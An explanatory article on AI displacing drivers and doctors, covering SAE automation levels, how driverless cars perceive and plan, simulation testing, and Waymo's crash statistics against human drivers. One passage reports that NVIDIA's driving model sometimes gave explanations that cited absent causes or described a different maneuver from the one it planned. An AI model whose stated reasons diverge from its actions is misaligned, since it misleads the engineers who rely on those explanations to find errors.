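# Advanced AI taking over decisions from drivers and doctors

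## What would it mean for AI to displace drivers and doctors?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now do some of the work of drivers and doctors. Passengers in several US cities can hail driverless taxis. In clinics, software reads scans and suggests diagnoses, and for a few tasks it issues a result before any doctor has looked at the case. An *autonomous decision* is one that takes effect without a human approving it first. A driverless taxi makes such a decision when it turns left, whereas a navigation app only suggests the turn to a driver, who still has to make it.

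In driving and medicine, machines have mostly taken over parts of the job at different times. People often picture displacement instead as a single event, in which the person leaves once the machine is good enough. But a person can lose most of the work and still be blamed for mistakes, so it helps to distinguish a system's general capability from the part of the job it does.

### Narrow AI, general-purpose models and superintelligence

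Narrow AI is a system built for one task, such as grading photographs of the retina for signs of diabetic eye disease. A general-purpose model is a large model trained on broad data that people can use for many tasks, including diagnosis and driving.

Superintelligence is a much stronger notion. In his 2014 book of that name, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined it as an intellect whose cognitive performance is far above that of humans "in virtually all domains of interest". Chess programs have been stronger than every human player for years, but they don't meet this definition because they can only play chess.

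Microsoft uses a narrower phrase, "medical superintelligence". *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025) applied it to work on MAI-DxO, a Microsoft system that correctly diagnosed up to 85% of a set of published cases, and Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) kept the phrase. When Microsoft set up a team for this work in 2025, IBTimes UK described the aim as superintelligence within defined specialties such as medicine, as opposed to general-purpose AI. The phrase therefore drops the breadth that Bostrom's definition of superintelligence requires. A system could earn Microsoft's label and still be useless at running a company or driving a car.

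A system can also be superhuman on one measure without being superintelligent, or even especially good at the rest of its job. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, found that driverless taxis from Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas. But a crash rate is an average over millions of miles, so a vehicle can beat the human average and still blunder where almost anyone would have coped. Similarly, diagnosing a disease from a written case is only part of a doctor's job, which also includes dealing with frightened patients who can't say where it hurts. Calling a system "superhuman" therefore means little unless you specify the task and the people it is being compared with.

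### Four parts of the job

A driver's or doctor's job has four parts: perceiving, deciding, acting and answering for the result. A driver sees a cyclist, chooses to wait, brakes, and answers to the police and an insurer if something goes wrong. A doctor hears a heart murmur, suspects a faulty valve, orders an ultrasound, and answers to the patient and the licensing board.

The usual technical reference for driving is SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard from an association of engineers. It breaks driving into subtasks that fit the first three parts fairly well. Monitoring the surroundings is perceiving, planning maneuvers is deciding, and steering, braking and signaling are acting. The subtasks don't include choosing where to go and when to leave, which the passenger still does even in a driverless car. They also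 don't include answering for the result, since SAE describes its categories as technical and not legal.

Machines can take over the parts one at a time:

- **Perceiving.** A blind-spot warning detects the car in the next lane and leaves the rest to the driver. Software that marks a shadow on a chest X-ray does the same for a radiologist.
- **Deciding.** A doctor examines a patient, types the findings into a general-purpose model and gets back a likely diagnosis and a treatment. The model has seen nothing for itself and will carry nothing out.
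- **Acting.** Old-fashioned cruise control holds whatever speed the driver set and responds to nothing outside the car. A dispensing robot in a pharmacy counts out the tablets that a doctor prescribed.

The roles can also be reversed, with the machine driving and a human helping when it gets stuck. In one SAE example, a driverless car stops because an object in its lane appears too large to drive over. A person elsewhere looks through the car's cameras, recognizes an empty bag and tells the car to proceed. SAE calls this remote assistance, in which staff outside the vehicle supply information or advice but the system does all the driving. If the remote person steered and braked, that would be remote driving, which SAE doesn't count as automation.

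Responsibility for the result stays with people and companies even when AI does the work, because software can't pay compensation or lose a license. It can move between them, but it doesn't have to move when the work does. SAE International notes that a driver who stops watching the road while a speed-keeping system is on still has the role of driver. Similarly, someone who falls asleep in a car that may call on them to take over is still the person who is supposed to take over. The organization's standard assigns roles based on the system's design, regardless of what people actually do behind the wheel, though courts may take a different view.

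### The levels of driving automation

SAE's scale runs from 0 to 5. It applies to whichever feature is switched on, so one car can operate at different levels during a single trip.

| Level | What the person does | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| 0: No automation | Drives | A car that brakes by itself in an emergency; a momentary intervention doesn't count as automation |
| 1: Driver assistance | Does the rest of the driving and supervises | Adaptive cruise control keeps a gap to the car ahead while the driver steers |
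| 2: Partial automation | Watches the road and corrects the system | A freeway feature steers and keeps the gap while the driver supervises |
| 3: Conditional automation | May stop watching, but must take over on request | A traffic-jam feature drives on the freeway and calls the driver back when traffic clears |
| 4: High automation | Rides as a passenger, within set conditions | A driverless taxi works inside a fixed area of a city |
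| 5: Full automation | Rides as a passenger wherever a typical driver could go | An owner sends the car to any airport to fetch the family |

Nobody sells the car in the last row. Level 4 is the highest level in use today, as Teoh and colleagues point out.

The biggest change for the human comes between Levels 3 and 4, where the system stops relying on a person to handle failures. When something breaks, a Level 3 system issues a request to intervene and keeps driving for at least several seconds, on the assumption that a person will respond. A Level 4 system must bring the car to a stable stop by itself, for instance by pulling onto the shoulder with the hazard lights on.

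The "set conditions" at Level 4 are the places, roads, speeds and weather in which the system's makers intend it to work, known as its *operational design domain*. One of SAE's examples is a vehicle that runs only inside a military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 mph. Waymo's domain used to exclude freeways. Teoh and colleagues compared its driverless cars with human drivers over 2021 to 2024, when that limit still applied, so they left freeway crashes and freeway miles out of the human data.

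The level is almost meaningless as a guide to ability without the domain. Airport shuttles on closed tracks have met the definition of Level 4 for decades, because almost nothing unexpected can get in their way. A Level 3 system on open roads in bad weather has a far harder job. SAE International states that Level 4 is not "better" than Level 3. The manufacturer assigns the level according to what it designed the feature to do, so no outside test can determine it. A small service area doesn't prove that the technology would fail beyond it, since a company may draw the boundary for commercial reasons. Even at Level 5, the definition allows the car to pull over and wait in a white-out snowstorm or a flood, as a sensible human would.

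SAE avoids the word "autonomous" because these systems run on algorithms and follow users' commands, so they are not self-governing, and because many of them may depend on outside help. A system can make autonomous decisions without being autonomous in this sense. For example, a taxi that needs remote assistance twice a day still spends the rest of its shift making decisions that nobody has approved.

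Driving doesn't fit the definition perfectly, because nobody can approve each use of the brakes in advance. Even at Level 2, the system steers first and the driver corrects it afterwards. Higher levels differ from Level 2 in whether anyone has the job of correcting the system.

### The medical counterpart

A medical decision can take hours or days to affect the patient, so, unlike in driving, a person can check the AI's answer before it matters or soon enough afterwards to undo it. Automation in medicine can therefore be graded roughly by when a clinician reviews the AI's answer.

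*AI that flags* only draws attention to a case. Software might scan the images waiting in a radiologist's queue and move a suspected brain bleed to the top. The radiologist still reads every image. But moving one patient up moves others down, so a bleed that the software misses may wait longer than it would have in an unsorted queue.

*AI that recommends* proposes an answer, such as an antibiotic and a dose, and a doctor accepts or changes it. The doctor formally makes the decision, but may exercise little judgment when the suggestions are nearly always right and the waiting room is full.

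*AI that decides with later review* counts as autonomous decision-making. For example, a program renews a repeat prescription, the pharmacy dispenses it, and a doctor reads the record the following week. The review protects that patient only if any harm develops slowly enough for the doctor to catch it. This is probably true of a skin cream but not of a drug that can stop the heart, in which case the review mostly protects later patients.

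*AI that decides alone* produces results that clinicians don't routinely see. For example, a camera photographs a patient's retina, the software finds no disease, and the patient goes home until next year's test.

The operational design domain matters as much in medicine as on the road, though doctors wouldn't use the term. The retinal software may be suitable for adults with diabetes photographed with one model of camera, but not for children or blurred pictures. The level of independence and the range of patients are separate choices, so a system can be highly independent but only for a very narrow range of patients.

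### What human error costs now

The case for handing over any of this work rests largely on how much harm people do now. Road crashes killed 1.16 million people worldwide in 2025, according to WHO's *Road deaths fall by 21% globally* (2026), and they are the leading cause of death between the ages of 5 and 29. The 21% is the fall in the death rate since 2011. A study in *The Lancet Public Health* put deaths in 2023 higher, at 1.34 million, as Adhiambo (2026) reported in *Road crashes kill 1.34 million, injure 51 million globally annually*. Most of the gap probably comes from differences in method, since two years of slow decline would explain only a small part of it. *Road deaths have declined globally since 1990 except in poorer countries* (Stobbe, 2026) notes that some countries lack complete data, so researchers have to estimate what is missing.

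Stobbe also reported that about 90% of road deaths occur in poorer countries. The driverless taxis with the best safety evidence run in places like Phoenix and San Francisco. Even a perfect one would not prevent most of the world's road deaths until it could work on very different roads at a price people in poorer countries could pay. Seat-belt laws and air bags are less common in those countries and would be a cheaper start.

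Road deaths in the United States are falling. An estimated 36,640 people died in 2025, down from 39,254 in 2024 and a peak of 43,230 in 2021, according to *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities And Fatality Rate* (2026) from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety agency. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* (2026) estimates 16,750 deaths in the first half of 2026, 2.5% fewer than a year earlier. The 2025 rate was about one death per 91 million miles driven, a distance that would take someone who drives 12,000 miles a year about 7,500 years to cover. The number of deaths is large mainly because Americans drive so much, so the ordinary driver is a harder standard to beat than the totals suggest.

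The best recent estimate of serious harm from misdiagnosis comes from *Burden of serious harms from diagnostic error in the USA* (Newman-Toker et al., *BMJ Quality & Safety*, 2023). It estimates that about 795,000 Americans die or are permanently disabled each year after a missed, late or wrong diagnosis, including about 371,000 who die. The researchers multiplied the yearly number of new strokes, serious infections, cancers and similar dangerous conditions by the share that doctors misdiagnose and the share of those patients who then come to serious harm, and extended the result to all other diseases. Their plausible range was 598,000 to 1,023,000, and more cautious assumptions lowered the total to 549,000.

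Taken at face value, the figures suggest that misdiagnosis kills ten times as many Americans as traffic does, but the misdiagnosis figure is less reliable. Officials count road deaths nearly one by one, whereas nobody counts misdiagnoses. If a doctor mistakes a stroke for an ear problem and the patient dies, the death certificate will record the stroke but not the mistake. Some of the 371,000 might also have died even with a prompt and correct diagnosis, so the figure may overstate how many lives a better diagnostician, human or machine, could save.

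## How does a driverless car decide what to do?

The software in a driverless car repeatedly plans the car's path for the next few seconds. The car follows only the first part of each path before a new one replaces it, so a plan made for an empty street can change as soon as somebody steps off the curb.

To choose a path, the software has to work out what is around the car and where everything is heading. For example, a car might be traveling at 25 mph toward a parked van when a pedestrian is about to walk out from behind it.

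### One decision, from sensors to brakes

Waymo's cars carry three main kinds of sensor. Cameras capture the color of traffic lights and the text on street signs. Lidar bounces laser light off the surroundings to measure distances and build a precise 3D outline. Radar uses radio waves to measure the speed of objects, and it works through heavy rain, fog and dust that would blind a camera. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) argues that safe driving at scale needs all three. Tesla relies on cameras alone. People drive using their eyes, so cameras can be enough in principle, but that doesn't show they are enough for today's software.

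Waymo's cars also carry a detailed map that the company prepares in advance. The software uses the map as another input, so it can spend more computing time on things the map doesn't show, such as a temporary stop sign.

Next, the car detects the objects around it. Waymo's software matches each lidar measurement to the corresponding pixels in the camera images, which lets it place every vehicle, pedestrian and traffic cone in three dimensions, according to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*. In early systems, a programmer chose what to record about each object, such as a car's type, its speed and whether its turn signal was on. Newer systems learn from data which details to keep, which might include the position of a pedestrian's head and legs.

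The software also tracks objects from one moment to the next, because detection alone can't show whether the pedestrian is walking or standing still. Tracking lets it work out each object's speed and direction, and keep estimating where someone is after they disappear behind the van.

The car next predicts what other road users will do. Waymo's MotionLM, a 2023 research model, predicts their paths one small movement at a time, using a method borrowed from chatbots, which build sentences one word at a time. In *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving*, Vanhoucke described this as treating driving as a conversation, because each road user's next move depends on what the others have just done. If two cars are about to merge into one lane, separate forecasts might have both going first, whereas a joint forecast can have one go and the other yield.

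The software then compares possible paths. Near the van it could hold its speed, slow down, or move left to leave more room. Moving left would be dangerous if a truck were coming the other way. In Waymo's cars, a separate safety layer checks every proposed path against traffic law and the limits of physics, and blocks any that risks a collision.

Finally, a controller turns the path into steering, acceleration and braking. It keeps comparing the car's actual position with the planned one and corrects the difference, for instance by braking harder if the car isn't slowing as expected.

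### When the car can't continue

Sometimes the car has no acceptable way to continue the trip, for example because a sensor has failed or fog has taken it outside its operational design domain. If the car is merely unsure, it may be able to ask for remote assistance. Otherwise it has to make the safe stop that Level 4 requires.

When a fault ends a trip, the car tries to reach what SAE's standard calls a *minimal risk condition*. It can stop in its lane or get out of traffic first, and the better option depends on what still works. A car with one broken camera might reach a parking space. If the main computer has failed, a backup may only be able to brake in a straight line. The car needs some backup for its computer, brakes and steering, because the fault could also disable the parts it would normally use to stop.

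A minimal-risk stop can still be dangerous if it leaves the car in a fast lane or on a railroad crossing, even when continuing would have been worse. A safe stop also depends on the software detecting that something is wrong. If it misreads the scene with high confidence, the car will keep driving.

### What faster reactions achieve

Suppose the pedestrian steps out from behind the van. The distance the car needs to stop is the distance it covers before the brakes come on, plus the distance it covers while braking:

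*stopping distance = speed × delay + speed² ÷ (2 × braking rate)*

At 25 mph the car covers 11.2 meters per second. If it brakes at 7 m/s², braking takes about 9 meters whether a human or a machine is driving. The total stopping distance differs because of reaction time. If a human takes 1.5 seconds to react, the car travels about 17 meters before it starts to slow and needs about 26 meters in total. If a machine takes 0.3 seconds, the car travels just over 3 meters before it starts to slow and needs about 12 in total.

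If the pedestrian is 15 meters away, the machine stops almost 3 meters short, while the human hits them at full speed before touching the brake. Both delays are assumptions, and an alert driver may react in less than 1.5 seconds, while one looking at a phone may take much longer. The machine's delay is at least plausible. *Alpamayo-R1* (NVIDIA, 2025) reported a delay of 99 milliseconds in road tests of an NVIDIA driving model, which would leave 0.2 seconds for the brakes to respond.

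But the calculation assumes that the software recognizes the pedestrian as soon as they appear. The car travels another 1.1 meters for every extra tenth of a second, so a machine that took 1.2 seconds longer to identify what was in front of it would lose its advantage. This could happen if the pedestrian were carrying a mattress or wearing a dinosaur costume. If the software never recognizes that there is something to stop for, its fast reactions don't help.

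The calculation also leaves out anticipation. A driver who sees a ball roll out from behind the van may slow to 15 mph, guessing that a child will follow. With the same 1.5-second delay, that driver needs only about 13 meters to stop, nearly matching the machine's stopping distance from 25 mph. Machines can anticipate too. Tesla has shown a case in which its software braked early in drizzle because the car ahead seemed likely to skid, hit the barrier and bounce back into its path. Anticipation is hard in rare scenes, and developers disagree about which design will handle them best.

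### One network or several parts

In a *modular* design, separate pieces of software handle perception, prediction and planning, and engineers decide what information passes between them. Waymo once used one model to detect pedestrians and another to tell when a light turned green. In an *end-to-end* design, one network takes in sensor data and produces a path or steering commands. It learns all the steps in between from examples of driving.

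Ashok Elluswamy, who runs Tesla's AI software, argued for end-to-end learning in a post reproduced in wallstreetcn's *Tesla's AI Head Reveals for the First Time the Methodology Behind FSD* (2025). In one of his examples, a large puddle covers the lane and the oncoming lane is empty. Most people would go around the puddle if they could see far enough ahead, but it is very hard to write a rule for how big the puddle or how long the view has to be. A network can learn this from examples of people driving. In another example, chickens are trying to cross the road and geese are content to stay where they are. In a modular system, the perception software might report both as "birds near road", leaving the planner no way to tell which birds are trying to cross.

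Modular systems are easier to test piece by piece. If a car hits a traffic cone, engineers can check whether the software missed the cone, misjudged its position or planned a bad path around it. They can also run thousands of labeled scenes through the perception software alone and count the objects it misses. Elluswamy accepts that modular systems may be easier to debug at first.

Engineers can test an end-to-end system by putting the car in a situation and seeing what it does. Modular systems need these tests too, since parts that work separately can fail together, and any test that works on an end-to-end system also works on a modular one. The advantage of the end-to-end design is that engineers can retrain the whole network on the outcome they care about, without redesigning the connections between parts. However, when an end-to-end system fails a test, it's harder to find out why.

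Tesla has its network produce extra outputs that people can inspect, including a 3D reconstruction of the scene and explanations in words. These are useful, but an explanation can be wrong even when the driving is fine. NVIDIA's researchers found that a model trained only to imitate examples could cite causes that weren't in the scene, or describe one maneuver and plan another. They then rewarded the model when its words matched its path, and consistency rose by 37%. That makes the explanations more useful for spotting errors, but a match doesn't prove that the stated reason produced the path.

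In practice the two designs have converged. Understanding AI points out that engineers can train a system end to end even if it has several parts, and Waymo does this. When the final path is poor, the training process adjusts all three large networks behind it. Wayve, a British company that promotes end-to-end learning, includes a "safety expert sub-system" in its diagram. NVIDIA pairs an end-to-end driving system with a conventional safety system that runs in parallel.

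Companies still disagree about how much structure a safe system needs. Waymo told Axios, in *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), that purely end-to-end systems could not meet its safety standard at its scale. Tesla, Wayve and another developer, Waabi, are betting that they can. Waymo has far more driverless miles than any of them, so its view deserves to be taken seriously. But it also benefits commercially if regulators come to expect the approach it has spent 15 years building, and Axios concluded that better AI could still prove it wrong.

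Waymo's extra safety layer may have a weakness too. According to the company's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), the layer uses the objects that the main model has identified. If the model missed the pedestrian, the layer might approve a path that hits them, unless it has another way to detect people.

### Using general-purpose models for rare scenes

Driving data contains very few burning cars. A *vision-language model*, which handles both images and text, can help because its training data covers far more than driving. Waymo trained one using Google's Gemini and gives the example of a vehicle on fire ahead with a clear lane past it. Software that only looked for open space might drive by, but Waymo's model can signal that the car should turn around or take another route.

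Vision-language models are too slow to control a car by themselves, and they are poor at judging exactly where things are. Waymo ran into both problems with EMMA, a research prototype built on Gemini. Waymo's current cars therefore run a vision-language model alongside a faster network that combines the sensor data. The faster network responds when a pedestrian steps out 15 meters ahead. The slower model is more useful when a police officer is directing traffic half a block away and there is time to interpret the hand signals.

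NVIDIA's Alpamayo-R1 links reasoning and driving more tightly. It takes in camera images and the car's recent motion, writes a short explanation of what the car should do and why, and then produces a path for about the next six seconds. The researchers compared it with a similar model that produced only paths. On difficult scenes, each model proposed six paths, and the researchers measured the average distance between the best one and the path a human driver had taken. That distance was 0.87 meters for Alpamayo-R1, about 12% less than the other model's 0.99 meters.

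This test is generous because a real car has to commit to one path, and the human's path isn't always the only safe one. The simulation results are more informative because the model's choices had consequences there. The reasoning model left the road 35% less often than NVIDIA's own baseline and had 25% fewer close encounters with other road users. This supports the idea that reasoning helps, but it doesn't show how the model compares with a person.

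General-purpose AI models can outperform specialist driving models at some kinds of reasoning about roads. On NVIDIA's benchmark of unfamiliar driving scenes, OpenAI's general-purpose GPT-5.5 scored 0.502, while NVIDIA's largest driving model, Alpamayo 2 Super, scored 0.433, according to NVIDIA (2026). But a good answer is of little use to a moving car unless it arrives in time and comes with a path the car can follow.

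### Fitting a large model into a car

The best models are often too big for the computer in a car. Alpamayo 2 Super has 34 billion parameters, the numbers a network learns during training. With seven cameras, it needed about 70 gigabytes of memory, more than the 64 gigabytes on NVIDIA's in-car computer.

Developers get around this with *distillation*, in which they train a large "teacher" model and then a smaller "student" that learns to reproduce the teacher's outputs or internal patterns. The student runs in the car, while the teacher stays in a data center. Waymo uses distillation for its cars and for its simulator, which also has to be efficient enough to cover enormous distances.

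Distillation can preserve much of the teacher's skill, but the student has less capacity and may lose some of what the teacher learned about rare scenes. A burning car might appear so rarely in the student's training that getting it wrong barely affects the average score. Developers therefore need to test the student itself, especially on rare scenes, rather than relying only on the teacher's results.

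### Learning to drive in simulation

Nobody can safely stage hundreds of real near-collisions to see how a driverless car reacts. The simplest alternative is to replay recordings of real drives and compare the software's choices with what happened. But the other road users in a recording can't respond to those choices. If the software brakes earlier than the original driver did, the car behind will carry on as if nothing had changed.

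A *closed-loop* simulation recalculates the scene after every action, so when the driverless car brakes, the car behind can brake too. It also reveals errors that build up. A car that drifts slightly left faces a slightly different scene, which may lead to a bigger mistake a second later. NVIDIA (2026) released a training system called AlpaGym to expose this kind of failure, which fixed recordings don't show.

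Until recently, engineers had to build simulated scenes largely by hand or reconstruct them from recorded drives. Learned simulators instead generate what the car's sensors would pick up. Waymo (2026) built one on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates interactive 3D worlds, and adapted it to produce lidar data as well as camera images. Engineers can request scenes such as a tornado or an elephant in the road. They can also replay a real drive and change what the car did, for example to check whether it could have safely gone ahead where it yielded.

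Tesla has a similar system that generates all eight of a car's camera views, and Elluswamy calls evaluation the hardest part of the problem. Wayve's version, which the company described in *GAIA-2* (2025), generates video from several camera views at once for roads in the UK, the US and Germany.

A simulator can produce realistic images and still show the wrong outcome. *ReSim* (2025) warned that simulators trained only on expert driving tend to produce futures that are safe but inaccurate. Expert drivers almost never steer toward pedestrians, so the simulator has few examples of what happens when a car does. It might show the pedestrian escaping unharmed, and a dangerous driving system would then pass the test. To address this, *ReSim* added examples of dangerous driving to the training data. According to Autonomous Vehicle International, Wayve says that early tests of its newer simulator,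 GAIA-3, closely match results on real roads. This is the right comparison to make, but a match on ordinary roads would be little evidence that the simulator is accurate in rare situations, such as when an elephant is on the road.

Waymo uses an AI "critic" to find poor driving in simulation and on the road, and says that without a good one the driving software would risk evaluating itself. But Waymo developed the driving software, the simulator and the critic from the same underlying model, so all three could share any blind spot it has. Real driving remains a necessary check because the behavior of real pedestrians doesn't depend on the model.

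### Where the companies stand in late 2026

Waymo had passed 200 million driverless miles by August 2026. Lambert (2026) reported in *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* that in October Waymo was still covering seven times as many miles each week as Tesla's robotaxis across the US, although Tesla had beaten it in Austin for one week.

Tesla is growing quickly from a much smaller base. By early September, its robotaxis had driven over one million miles with no safety monitor in the car, up from 380,000 in late July (James, 2026, *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*). On December 2 the company announced a total of 10 million "autonomous" miles. It wasn't clear whether that included miles with a human supervisor (Kothari, *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*), so the two figures may not be comparable. Some of Tesla's robotaxis in Austin and Dallas are Cybercabs,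 which have no steering wheel or pedals.

Wayve is at an earlier stage. It began carrying Uber passengers in London in September 2026, with a licensed driver at the wheel ready to intervene. London's transport authority approved up to 15 cars for a one-year trial (Nordqvist, 2026, *Uber and Wayve begin supervised autonomous rides in London*).

NVIDIA mainly supplies technology to other companies. It planned to bring its driving software to US roads during 2026 in the Mercedes-Benz CLA, as a Level 2 system that the driver has to supervise. The Alpamayo models are a separate effort. In August, NVIDIA expected the first production cars using distilled versions of them around late 2026 or early 2027.

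## Are driverless cars safer than human drivers?

Waymo's cars have far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers do in the same areas. The evidence is strong, but it comes from a handful of American cities with little snow. Waymo's cars haven't yet driven enough miles for anyone to compare their death rate with that of human drivers with confidence, and other companies don't publish enough data for outsiders to calculate a crash rate.

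### Waymo's crash record

Waymo publishes its crash rates on a safety page that it updates every few months. By the end of June 2026, its cars had covered 271.3 million *rider-only miles*, the company's name for miles with no human driver in the vehicle, including some driven with the car empty. Waymo had reported 170.7 million through December 2025, so more than a third of the driving took place in the first half of 2026.

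Waymo's cars had 0.01 crashes causing serious injury or death per million miles, compared with an estimated 0.21 for human drivers. Waymo calculates that this is 55 fewer crashes, or 94.8% fewer, than human drivers would have had over the same distance. That works out to 3 crashes instead of about 58. For crashes causing any injury, the difference was 841, or 82.1%, with about 183 crashes instead of 1,024.

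Luck may have kept the count as low as three. But if Waymo's true average over this distance were 8.8, the chance of a count of three or fewer would be only 1 in 40, and 8.8 is still 85% below 58.

The count could also be incomplete. Waymo includes a crash only if the police report records a death or an incapacitating injury, and it marks the case "unknown" if it can't get the report in time. *Has a Waymo Car Ever Caused a Fatal Accident?* (Reyes, 2026), a page from a Texas injury law firm, reports four Waymo crashes labeled serious in federal data for June 2025 to July 2026 alone. Those labels don't match the police categories, so some of the four may not belong in Waymo's count. Even if the correct count were nine, it would be 84% below the human figure.

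The improvement varies by type of crash. Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, where human drivers would have had 404. It had 7 crashes that injured pedestrians, compared with 93 for human drivers. The difference was much smaller for rear-end crashes, 88 compared with 169, because a car can do little to stop a distracted driver from hitting it from behind. Rear-end crashes make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes.

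### How Waymo estimates the human rate

Waymo's researchers start with police crash records and official estimates of miles driven in the counties where its cars operate. They keep only passenger vehicles and leave out freeways.

They then count the vehicles in crashes rather than the crashes. Suppose two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash per 200 miles driven, but one crashed vehicle per 100 miles. Waymo counts each of its own cars separately, so its rate should be compared with the rate of crashed vehicles.

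The researchers then correct for crashes that are never reported to the police. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, so they divide the recorded human injury rate by 0.68, which raises it by 47%. Without this correction, the expected number of injury crashes would drop from 1,024 to about 696, and Waymo's advantage would drop from 82% to 74%. The researchers do not make this correction for serious-injury or airbag crashes.

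Finally, the researchers adjust for location, because crashes are more common in dense parts of a city. They give each area the same weight in the human crash rate as it has in Waymo's driving. The adjusted human rate is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix.

Waymo's crash data come from reports it files under NHTSA's *Standing General Order*, which since 2021 has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving, whoever was at fault. The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* reproduces a report from June 2026. The incident counts as a Waymo crash even though the Waymo was waiting at a red light in Scottsdale when a speeding SUV hit it. The SUV's driver went to the hospital with serious injuries. The published version hides the street names and wrongly places Scottsdale in California.

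Waymo's figures leave out crashes in which nothing touched its car, because police records leave out untouched vehicles too, and this could hide some harm. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* describes an SUV that tried to drive around a Waymo on a freeway and hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Waymo's figures would omit a similar crash on a city street unless something hit the Waymo. The figures for human drivers have the same gap, but it matters more if driverless cars stop in awkward places more often than people do.

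### An independent check

The best outside evidence is the study by Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers. They used the same federal crash reports as Waymo, but to account for minor and unreported crashes, they read the description of each driverless crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police, instead of raising the crash figure for human drivers. They tried to ignore the cost of the sensors and the company name on the car, since either might make a report more likely.

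The analysis began with 1,692 records from July 2021 to December 2024. Removing duplicates left 977 separate incidents. The analysis then excluded cases in which a person was driving, the car was not on a public road, or there was no real crash, such as a parking-gate arm coming down on a car. That left 736 crashes from all companies. Of these, 159 were judged reportable or possibly reportable, and 64 of those involved a Waymo with no human driver.

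Waymo's cars had driven about 50 million miles in that time, so their rate was 1.28 crashes per million miles. The rate for human drivers in the same urban areas was 4.06. Waymo's rate was therefore 68% lower in the study, with a 95% confidence interval of 60% to 75%.

The judgments were subjective, but some evidence suggests they were sensible. The federal data listed police involvement in 68% of the crashes the researchers called reportable and only 16% of those they called unreportable. The researchers also counted every "maybe" as reportable, which made Waymo look worse.

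The table sets their results beside Waymo's more recent figures for crashes with any injury.

| City | Waymo, all reportable crashes per million miles (Teoh and colleagues) | Humans, same measure | Difference | Difference for injury crashes only | Waymo's own figure for injury crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.10 | 4.63 | −76% | −81% | −71% |
| San Francisco | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35% | −76% | −90% |
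| Los Angeles | 1.16 | 4.01 | −71% | −77% | −65% |
| Austin | 3.60 | 3.48 | +3% | No Waymo injury crashes | −84% |
| All | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% | −81% | −82% |

Waymo's crash rate in Austin was 3% higher than the human rate, but this result is almost meaningless because it comes from two crashes in 555,000 miles. With one fewer crash, Waymo's rate would have been 48% lower than the human rate.

The overall results for injury crashes are nearly identical, at 81% and 82%. In Phoenix and Los Angeles, the independent study's results were more favorable to Waymo than those of the company's analysis. Waymo therefore probably didn't reach its headline figure by picking a convenient method. However, both analyses rely on Waymo's count of the miles its cars drove, and nobody else publishes a count to check it against.

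### Why the San Francisco figures differ

In San Francisco, Teoh and colleagues found that driverless cars had 35% fewer crashes than human drivers, while Waymo reports 90% fewer. Most of this gap arises because the 35% includes crashes that only damaged property. For injury crashes alone, the IIHS data show 76% fewer.

The 35% is probably too low, because California's police records are missing many minor crashes. Waymo (2025) gave this as a reason to stop showing comparisons of all police-reported crashes on its main safety page. Waymo benefited from dropping them, but the IIHS data fit its explanation. Someone was hurt in 53% of the recorded crashes of human-driven cars around San Francisco, compared with 29% in Phoenix. Part of that difference comes from Arizona's lower threshold for reporting damage, which is $300 compared with California's $1,000. The rest is more likely to reflect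 missing records than unusually harmful crashes.

The mileage data may be wrong too. The official estimate of miles driven by people around San Francisco jumped 29% in 2024, which made their crash rate look lower. The IIHS researchers suspected an error or a change in reporting, but found that the jump made little difference to their overall conclusions.

Much of the remaining gap between 76% and 90% for injury crashes probably comes from location. The IIHS study compared Waymo with drivers across a region that includes Oakland and other surrounding areas, while Waymo was driving mostly in San Francisco. Waymo's method adjusts for the city's denser streets, which is fairer in principle, but the result depends on how well the adjustment works.

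Waymo's injury crash rate still looks lower in a rough comparison without the location adjustment. The IIHS rate for human drivers around San Francisco was 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, or 1.87 after correcting for unreported crashes. Waymo's own figure there, which includes minor injuries that IIHS left out, is 0.67, or 64% below the corrected human rate.

### Deaths

Waymo doesn't publish a separate death rate because its cars haven't driven enough miles for a statistically reliable comparison. In the United States, about one person dies for every 91 million miles driven, so even a dangerous car could travel a long way without a fatal crash.

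The *rule of three* gives the number of miles driverless cars must travel without a death to show that their death rate is below a given level. Suppose every mile carries the same small chance *p* of a death. The chance of driving *n* miles without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−*pn*). This falls to 5% when *pn* is about 3. So after *n* miles with no deaths, you can be 95% confident that the death rate is no higher than 3/*n* per mile.

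A car would therefore have to drive about 273 million miles (3 × 91 million) without a death to show that it is at least as safe as the American average. *Driving to Safety* (2016), by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, puts the distance at 275 million miles, using a slightly older death rate. Schneier's *AI vs. Human Drivers* cites that paper as an argument for finding other ways to measure safety. The required distance also depends on which drivers the car is compared with. Brookings' *The evolving safety and policy challenges of self driving cars* quotes an estimate by Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University that unimpaired drivers go about 200 million miles between deaths. Showing that a car is as safe as they are would take 600 million miles without a death.

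Waymo has now driven almost exactly the distance that Kalra and Paddock calculated, but not without a death. Reyes lists three fatal crashes involving its cars through August 2026:

- **San Francisco, January 2025.** A speeding Tesla hit an empty Waymo that was waiting at a red light, and a 27-year-old man died in the multi-vehicle crash. Police arrested the Tesla's driver for vehicular manslaughter, according to Humanoid Liability's *Waymo 2025 incident tracker*. NBC Bay Area reported that Waymo blamed human-driven cars.
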